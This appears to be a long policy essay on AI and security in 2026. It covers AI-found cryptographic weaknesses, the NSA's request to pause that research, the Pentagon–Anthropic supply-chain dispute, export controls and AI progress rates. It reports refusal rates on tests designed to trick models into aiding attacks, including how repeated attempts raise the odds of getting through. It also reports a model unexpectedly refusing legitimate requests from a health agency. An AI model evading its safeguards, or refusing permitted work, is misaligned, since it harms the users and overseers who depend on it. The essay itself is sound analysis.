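Real attacks have so far been less inventive than those in the test. The NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026 found that AI makes attacks "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute", according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. But 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a genuine account. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said AI had exposed gaps left by years of neglected upkeep and a failure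 to take basic precautions. The NCSC handled 80 nationally significant incidents that year.

The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may have come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports on a cyber attack that Prime Minister Andy Burnham called "AI-enabled". Its victims included the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British state benefits, and some of the department's services were still offline a week later. Burnham did not say how much of the attack depended on AI.

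The most likely reason for the gap between the test and these attacks is that most criminals don't have an unrestricted copy of a frontier model. AISI thinks that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, may have comparable abilities in 2027. If so, the familiar attacks seen in 2026 are weak evidence about what attackers will do a year later.

### More flaws than repairs

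AI can find unknown flaws in software, as Anthropic's Mythos did in large numbers, and may find them faster than people can repair them. Repair is slow because a person has to confirm each report, change the program without breaking it, and get users to install the new version.

The resulting backlog could be temporary. If a program has 1,000 flaws, and AI finds 100 a month while the maintainers fix 60, then after ten months AI will have found them all and 400 will still need repair. The maintainers would fix the last of these about seven months later. During those 17 months, attackers would have an unusually long list of known weaknesses, but afterwards the program would be safer than it had ever been. The maintainers can catch up only if new code adds fewer than 60 flaws a month.

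### Secrets that anyone could discover

AI also threatens the secrecy of dangerous knowledge that no thief could reach. Pruet and colleagues distinguish between social and technological secrets. A social secret is a fact about the human world, such as what ministers said in private about a war plan. Locks and loyal staff protect it, as does the difficulty of predicting what people will do. A technological secret is a fact about how the physical world works, such as an effect that makes a weapon possible. Someone clever enough can work it out without stealing anything.

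In the 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met send each other secret messages. The agency kept the discovery to itself, but a few years later researchers elsewhere found the same idea and published it.

Social secrets may become easier to guess. Statistical methods can already infer a lot about people's behaviour, and Pruet and colleagues suggest that, at the extreme, AI could approximate what was said in a closed meeting without a bug or a leak. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, told them that enemies could use AI to find American operations from their patterns. A government can partly defend itself by varying its routines.

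A technological secret lasts only until another person or machine thinks of it. Suppose five teams in the world can look for a discovery, and each has a 2 per cent chance of making it in a given year. The secret then has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the year. If AI enables 100 teams to look, each with the same odds, that chance falls to 13 per cent.

Searching for ways to break codes is also getting cheaper. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* estimates that half a dozen experts might need a year and around a million dollars to produce one promising idea, while generating and testing a thousand ideas with AI would cost a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, a million dollars buys more than three million ideas, so AI would be the better investment even if each of its ideas were a million times less likely to work.

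This calculation assumes that the ideas are really different and that checking them takes few resources. Codebreaking methods are easy to check because they either recover the message or don't. Checking a new weapon usually requires experiments, which take far more resources even with AI's help.

Governments may not know when they have lost a secret of this kind, because a rival that makes the same discovery in a data centre leaves few traces and has every reason to stay quiet. The United States keeps some information secret for 50 or 75 years and the designs of its most destructive weapons indefinitely. Pruet and colleagues say the country needs to find out whether it will still be able to keep secrets for that long.

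### The weaknesses in encryption

Encryption gave governments their first serious case of this problem. Much internet encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as finding which two large prime numbers produce a given product. In 1994 a mathematician showed that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve some of these problems quickly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since issued "post-quantum" standards based on different problems, and organisations are slowly switching to them.

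In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began warning the US government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

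Accounts differ on what the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to do about their cryptography research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency asked them to suspend it. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, under which small teams could continue in close coordination with the agency. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies paused.

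The secret held for months, but rumours spread in late November and were confused with a different discovery. Anthropic had privately shown several cryptographers some findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the post-quantum standards. According to Zvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, one person who had been briefed posted a scrambled version of the paper's title on 29 November, and somebody had unscrambled it by the next morning. Anthropic published the papers that evening. Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* that a group of outside cryptographers found no practical threat to the standards.

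On 2 December the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum encryption, sooner than even the companies had expected. Eight large technology companies backed the government's guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technical director, confirmed that there had been a new and valid discovery, but said there was no immediate danger.

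Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also moved the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, but announced no pause.

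Replacing weak encryption quickly makes sense even if nobody can break it yet, because an attacker can store encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years, the hospital takes five years to change its encryption, and someone breaks the old encryption in year ten. An attacker who stored the records sent during those five years could then read them while they are still sensitive. If the change had taken one year, only about a fifth as many records would be exposed. Broken encryption could also let an enemy forge military messages, which would add to the dangers facing nuclear command.

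### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that caution about publishing a discovery is different from slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) supports closer coordination with security agencies and disclosure delays that give defenders time to respond. But people trust a code because experts have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though the argument is common among cryptographers.

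The case for a pause is that the research produces a method worth stealing. If American companies are years ahead and their security is poor, stealing from them could be the quickest way for a rival to get it. But if rivals are close behind, a pause mostly delays the warning. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that the United States and China are probably only months apart, which supports Goldwasser, since replacing the world's encryption will take years. The NSA could also hardly have issued its December warning if nobody had looked for the weaknesses.

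The companies quoted Goldwasser in their statement, but their precautions will slow some research. They are keeping their methods private and strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used codes. An academic who wants to test a code may get less help from AI than the companies' own staff do. Cryptography has relied on open scrutiny as a norm for decades, but outsiders now have to take the most important result on trust.

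After even a bare warning, a rival that thought the search was hopeless knows that two companies succeeded, and may decide that its own search is worth a few million dollars of compute. But few organisations would rush to replace their encryption without being told why. The companies and the government chose to reveal that the weaknesses exist but not how to find them, which seems a reasonable compromise as long as organisations replace their encryption quickly.

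### Giving defenders a head start

Security researchers have long told a program's makers about a flaw before telling the public. AI companies now do something similar with whole models, giving selected users access first. When Anthropic withheld Mythos in April, it let selected partners use the model to look for flaws in their own systems, and it later allowed them to share their findings more widely. OpenAI said in September that Astra had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

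Companies also rely on models to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of getting through at least once. However, a real attack needs help with many steps, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Refusals probably stop many casual attackers and delay determined ones.

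What the companies publish depends on how much harm it could do, as their three cryptographic disclosures in 2026 illustrate.

| Discovery | What it affected | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | A proposed signature scheme and a weakened version of a common cipher, neither in use | Detailed findings |
| Anthropic, November | The mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, but only for keys far larger than real ones | Papers, after cryptographers had seen them privately |
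| Anthropic and OpenAI, December | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet | That the weaknesses exist, but not the methods |

The July findings in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) show the benefit of early testing because they exposed a weakness in the signature scheme before anyone depended on it.

A head start helps only defenders who can act on it. In August more than 100 companies warned that hospitals, water treatment plants and other essential services had only months to prepare, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A large software company can start using a new model the week it is released, but a water utility may run equipment that nobody can update without shutting it down. If AISI is right about open models, the utility has until some time in 2027 to prepare.

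### Whether attack or defence gains

Attackers probably gain from advanced AI in the short run. They need only one unrepaired flaw, they can use a new model the day they get it, and they lose little if it makes a mistake. Defenders have to test each repair while keeping services running. Haigh wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, which few can do now.

The long run looks better for defenders, at least for maintained software. They can search their own code for flaws before releasing it, with full access that outside attackers usually lack, and each repair protects every user who installs it. Encryption may favour defenders even more. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that AI had become good at codebreaking at an ideal time, because the world was already replacing its codes and could still choose ones that survived. That would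 not help if AI undermined all the hard mathematical problems on which codes could be based.

Old equipment is the main exception. The NCSC's annual report describes energy systems that were never meant to be connected to the internet, and such systems will become worth attacking as attacks get cheaper. This will probably widen the gap between organisations that can rebuild their systems and those that can't, such as many hospitals and local governments.

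Better measurements could show whether defenders are catching up. The number of recorded flaws is a poor measure because it rises whether attackers or defenders find them. The time between a flaw's discovery and its repair would be a better one, especially when compared with the time attackers take to exploit it. Researchers could also use a stronger model to search the same program again after its maintainers had fixed everything from the first search. If the model found far fewer flaws, the supply would be running out, but if it found just as many, there would be much less reason to expect a lasting advantage for defenders.

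AISI could test the short run more directly by running Zero Energy with a human or AI security team trying to stop the attack. It already plans to compare models that start outside the network with models that start inside.

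## Governments and the companies that build frontier models

Private companies found the weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA could only ask them to pause. For most of the twentieth century, governments had more control over the technologies most important to their security. They employed the scientists who built the atomic bomb. When they bought missiles or submarines from private firms, they usually set the requirements, paid for the development and decided who else could buy the result. AI companies, by contrast, build frontier models mainly for businesses and the public, and armies and spy agencies are one group of customers among many.

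A government can respond to frontier models by buying them, restricting who else gets them, or taking charge of the work of the companies that build them. In 2026 the US government did the first two with Anthropic's models and threatened the third.

As a customer, the Pentagon had little leverage over Anthropic. Their 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, and by the following autumn investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion. But the government also had legal powers that ordinary customers lack.

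### How AI became a security matter

Securitisation is the process by which a government comes to treat a matter as one of national security, which brings secrecy and exceptional powers. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe how it happens. Someone in authority presents a matter as a threat to survival, an audience accepts this, and the government takes measures that the normal rules would not allow. If the audience rejects the claim, the attempt fails. The term applies to real dangers as well as imagined ones.

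The US government made two claims of this kind about AI in 2026. In March it said that Anthropic, a supplier, was a danger to the armed forces. Federal agencies began dropping the company's products the day the president told them to, though a judge in California later rejected the government's case. In June the government treated two models as too dangerous to offer freely to foreigners, and Anthropic complied. Secrecy followed as well, with the administration refusing in early November to release information about its framework for testing models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

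*When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes the overall change as a shift from viewing AI as commercial software to viewing it as a strategic national asset. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was the first public test of what this shift meant for a company.

### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin described what followed, mostly from undisputed evidence, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's terms of use were less restrictive than those for commercial customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance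 with these limits in place, after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* notes that Anthropic has said such weapons may one day prove critical for national defence. Better models would weaken the objection to autonomous weapons but not the objection to surveillance, which rests on a gap in the law.

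In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI permit any lawful use. On 24 February he met Amodei, called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

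Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. Within hours, OpenAI made a deal to supply the Pentagon, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *From Oversight to Coercion*. Anthropic received formal notice of its designation on 4 March. No American company had publicly received such a designation before, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

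The Pentagon based its case on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company had wanted a role in approving operations. Michael later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them to request an exception to one of the two limits.

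Another complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Judge Lin found nothing in the record showing what had worried the executive. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

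The government did not always act as if it believed Michael's warning. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said "we are very close here". The military kept using Claude in the war on Iran, but it had a good reason, since replacing software in the middle of a war takes time and Hegseth had allowed six months. The need for a transition doesn't explain why, according to news reports, the NSA and NASA began using Mythos, a new model from the same company, in April.

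### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, which define a supply-chain risk differently. The company challenged each designation in a different court.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 response to attacks on military networks | Passed in 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
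| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | Judge Lin struck down the designation on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September |

Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252, that the Pentagon had skipped required steps, and that the law did not let Hegseth tell contractors to drop the company altogether. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

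The judge gave little weight to the government's fear of sabotage. Anthropic had presented evidence that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. An installed model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon tests each new one before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's conduct in the press.

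In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao reached the opposite result under the 2018 law, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas held that a company "manipulates" a product by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive does not matter, though he had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the reasoning in detail.

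The majority accepted that Anthropic could not interfere with an installed model. But Anthropic trained each version, and some versions had refused requests from government users, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. One known set of refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency that had been using the commercial version of Claude. Judge Lin noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

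A model that refuses unexpectedly in combat is dangerous, even if nobody can alter it remotely. But any company's model might do this, so the risk by itself is a reason to test every model carefully. The case against Anthropic in particular depends on the company's willingness to train its limits into Claude.

Henderson argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, just as a park rule against "cars, motorbikes and other vehicles" probably doesn't cover a pram. On this reading, the law covers hostile or deceptive interference, but not a company that openly enforces restrictions its customer knows about. National Law Review's commentary warns that the majority's reading could reach ordinary business practices. A software company could "deny" the government access by cutting off customers who don't pay, or "manipulate" its product by sending out updates.

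The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Judge Lin saw retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit saw a contract dispute, noting that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a deal during years of public advocacy by Anthropic. Each view explains part of the evidence. The Pentagon would probably not have designated Anthropic if the company had accepted the contract. But Michael's memo listed the company's "hostile manner through the press" as a factor that had increased the risk, and a supplier's comments to journalists don't affect how its software works.

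Anthropic's victory in California therefore gave it only partial relief. Judge Lin's injunction is permanent, but the other designation remains in force, so contractors must still keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government needed only one court win to keep this restriction in place.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December.

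### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can vote out the board of an AI company. A missile's maker does not choose its targets, and soldiers need to know before a battle whether their equipment will work. Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

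Anthropic's best argument is that declining a sale does not reduce the government's authority. Similarly, an engineer may refuse to certify an aircraft for weather it was not built for, and the air force can look for another aircraft. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Kelly Dunbar, the company's lawyer, told the appeals court that the government could simply not buy Claude if the model did not meet its needs. Amodei had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

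A supplier's refusal matters more when there are fewer other suppliers. Michael complained in March that the Pentagon was "dependent on this one provider", and a refusal by a sole supplier works like a veto. By May the Pentagon had announced deals with eight companies, which made it much easier to do without Claude. Both arguments can therefore be right. An elected government should decide what its army does, and a company should be able to decline to take part. Neither principle requires the government to harm a company's other business, as Hegseth's February order would have done.

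When the military has many suppliers, it is also harder for any of them to keep a limit on how their models are used. If one company refuses a contract and a rival accepts it, the first loses the money and the military gets the capability anyway. Homeland Security News Wire compares this to the prisoner's dilemma that can push rival states to arm. According to Reason, OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes" and rules out autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can change its own policy, so it can remove the part of this limit that depends on that policy.

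### From early access to export controls

The dispute over Claude was about what the government could do with a model. Separate decisions concerned who else could use the most capable models, and when.

Anthropic itself limited access to Mythos at first, out of caution. According to Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the first partners to get it in April included no firms or governments outside the United States. When Anthropic told the US government that it planned to give more users access, the government intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing capacity.

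In June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before their release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Early access lets officials test a model for dangerous abilities and gives them a head start on attackers, as Anthropic's partners had with Mythos. During that period, American agencies also have a model that almost nobody else has.

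On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further, telling Anthropic to get an export licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain in *Sovereign by necessity?* that this included foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone worldwide, including Americans.

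The models, including Claude Fable 5, returned on 1 July. According to Leicht's *Locked Down*, Anthropic had to explain and demonstrate the software that detects and blocks dangerous requests before the government would accept Fable 5. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Since OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, this is some evidence that officials were worried about what the models could do and were not just continuing their quarrel with Anthropic, although they had given Anthropic an order rather than a request.

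On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made broader voluntary commitments by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* explains that the administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence". The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

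### Licensing without a licensing law

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission before it can sell its product. Only one of the four measures formally required this.

| Measure | Legal form | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Voluntary framework | The government can get models up to 30 days before release |
| Export-control directive | Binding order requiring licences for foreign users | Nobody could use two models until 1 July |
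| GPT-5.6 | Government request | OpenAI limited the initial release |
| White House Accord | Voluntary commitments | Six companies have deadlines for safety teams and auditors |

Lawfare's analysis nevertheless calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice, because the binding power changes how companies treat the voluntary requests. Suppose early access delays a new model by 30 days and costs its developer $5 million a day, or $150 million in all, while a forced withdrawal of the company's best models would cost it $1 billion. Cooperating is then cheaper if the company thinks refusing carries more than a 15 per cent chance of a withdrawal. Before June, many executives would probably have put that chance close to zero, but Anthropic's experience gave them a reason to raise it.

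Companies cooperate partly out of fear, but Leicht thinks they also do so because their own products increasingly alarm them. A company chose to limit the release of Mythos before a government did. So a company's compliance does not show that anyone forced it to comply. A clearer test would be a case in which a company refused a request and the government did nothing.

The White House Accord is the least like a licence, because missing its deadlines does not by itself stop a company from selling a model. Its effect will depend on what the January standards require and whether the government starts treating an auditor's approval as a condition for release or federal contracts.

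An informal system has the advantage of speed. Officials can act within days and reverse a mistake just as quickly, as they did with Anthropic's models after 19 days. Congress would have needed far longer to pass a law, and advances in the models might have made it outdated by then.

But a written licensing law usually also protects the applicant. It sets out what companies must prove, gives officials a deadline and lets a court review the result. A company that agrees to an unpublished request gets none of these protections, and it has little to challenge in court because it formally agreed by choice. Competitors and the public cannot tell whether officials held two companies to the same standard.

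### Countries that can lose access

Anthropic's users in allied countries had no say in the June withdrawal. Businesses and government departments abroad lost the models without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski say these users had no contractual remedy, and describe access to frontier models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies.

This matters most for security. A hospital can manage with last year's software for writing letters, but the protection it needs against intruders depends on what the intruders are using. Leicht makes a similar point about trading and cyber conflict, where no level of ability is good enough if an opponent has more. Defenders who lose access to a model may face attackers who still have an equally good one. Woodward and Rogoyski think basic security failings are still a bigger problem than lack of access, but they expect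 the exposure to grow as models improve.

Few countries could afford the obvious remedy, which is to build their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of developing a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, if matching the frontier cost $1 billion today, it would cost between $8 billion and $43 billion in three years. The United States and China also control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models.

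A cheaper option is for a government to run someone else's model on computers in its own country. If the model's weights are available to download, nobody can switch off a copy the government already has. The best evidence on how good a substitute this would be comes from British and American government tests in July of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, it completed 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

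An ally that kept a copy of an openly released model would lose some capability if it were cut off from American models, but far from all of it. The supplier is usually Chinese, however, so relying on such a copy may make the ally less dependent on Washington but cause a dispute with it. Leicht also thinks Chinese companies may be moving away from open release, in which case a country could keep its old copies but get no new ones.

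Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend several protections at once, including negotiated guarantees of access, downloadable models, computing capacity shared among neighbours, and better basic security. Leicht worries more that countries will be tempted to pursue self-sufficiency. A country that shields a weak domestic AI industry forces its other companies to use worse tools, then has to protect those companies too. Leicht would rather middle powers bargain for American models and get good at using them.

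These positions overlap more than they appear to, because a country with no fallback has little to bargain with. A modest supply of computers and downloaded models would make a cut-off less damaging, and therefore less useful as a threat, even though it would not match the frontier. The United States has its own reason to offer guarantees, because customers are less likely to rely on products that can be withdrawn suddenly. Dean Ball, who wrote the first draft of the Trump administration's AI policy agenda, told Reason that American dominance in AI means widespread use of American products.

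### Whether state control can be shaped

Leicht thinks much more state control is inevitable. States have repeatedly taken control of technologies that threatened their monopoly on force, such as tanks and missiles, and officials who see models break into computer networks will not accept a company's assurance that misuse is unlikely. States also have the means to act, because frontier AI depends on large data centres, scarce chips and investors whom a government can easily frighten.

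The main counterexample is encryption. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption and largely failed, because anyone could copy the software. Leicht replies that AI is easier to control because it needs so much hardware. That is true of training a frontier model and of selling access to one from a data centre, but much less true of a model that people have downloaded, which they can copy much as they copied encryption software. The prediction therefore looks strong for the companies at the frontier and weaker for those a few months behind.

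Leicht advises accepting that control is coming and preventing any one group from holding all of it. Civilian agencies should share it with intelligence agencies, Congress with the president, and outside bodies with the government. Otherwise, spies or political appointees could end up in charge of the most capable models with nobody able to overrule them.

*From Oversight to Coercion* describes a different danger, that a government can pressure companies into obedience without censoring them. The government can call their safety rules ideological, as the administration did in its 2025 order against "woke AI", and reserve valuable contracts for companies without such rules. A security label adds to the pressure because courts hesitate to question it. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one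 company against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The events of 2026 support both concerns. Frontier models pose risks that a government would be reckless to ignore. But a judge found, on a full record, that officials had used a security power to punish a critic, and another court upheld a similar designation by reading the law in a way that could cover many ordinary suppliers. The danger of abuse is a strong reason to divide the power, as Leicht recommends, but it also makes dividing it harder, because the officials who would have to share the power benefit from keeping it.

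Courts alone are a slow check. Anthropic got a preliminary order in California within a month, but the final ruling took six months, and the other designation has stayed in force throughout. A smaller company might not have survived that long, and if it expected to fail before a ruling, it would have had good reason to accept the Pentagon's terms in February.

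## How far ahead governments should plan

When a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, businesses, laws and habits have grown up around it, making it hard to change. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). For example, a city could easily have planned its streets around trams in 1910, when nobody could picture the traffic of 1970. Once that traffic had built up, clearing it would have meant rebuilding the city.

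Anticipatory governance means making rules or building institutions for a technology's effects before they appear. Almost everyone in the AI debate accepts some of it, but they disagree about how much to do now, partly because they disagree about how fast AI is changing.

### The pace of progress

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they would grow tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two years, and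 Congress often takes longer than that to pass a law.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error matters less for planning than its size suggests, because if horizons double every 3.6 months, it changes the date at which models reach a given level by only about four months.

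Whether the tests resemble real work is more doubtful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. METR's best time horizon at a similar success rate was roughly nine times as long, though it came from different tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI is also improving more slowly on real work than METR's trend suggests, so the gap is growing. Models also seem weaker at judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

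Progress could also speed up if AI helps to build better AI, known as recursive self-improvement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with access to internal data estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the difference. The uncertainty range was wide, about 1.3 to 3 times, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, so legislators have to plan around an estimate they cannot check.

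### Waiting for evidence of harm

The libertarian writer Adam Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation", under which companies may build and release AI without asking first. Governments would enforce existing laws and help industries set voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, reject this policy for the most powerful AI but cite history that supports it. They think strict regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because countries kept burning fuels that polluted the air. They also think the American government was right to leave the early internet largely alone.

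Regulators often know less than engineers about what a rule will cost, and nobody can count the products that a rule prevented. Even Amodei, who wants strict rules for frontier models, worries in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI will discover drugs faster than regulators can approve them, a process that typically takes seven or eight years.

Permissionless innovation works best when the harm is limited and a court can make whoever caused it pay. Winter and Bullock point out that hardly anyone would apply it to private ownership of nuclear weapons. A court also cannot compensate the public for damage to a political norm.

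Waiting can also lead to clumsier rules. The sudden export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, for example, cut off Americans as well as foreigners. Officials who had prepared for such a decision might have found a narrower way to carry it out.

### Resilience to many kinds of harm

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products with them, and adopting those products. They say adoption can go only as fast as people and organisations change. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, or society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Measures would include reporting accidents, protecting whistleblowers and helping defenders to use AI. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, partly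 because everyone would then depend on those organisations not to fail.

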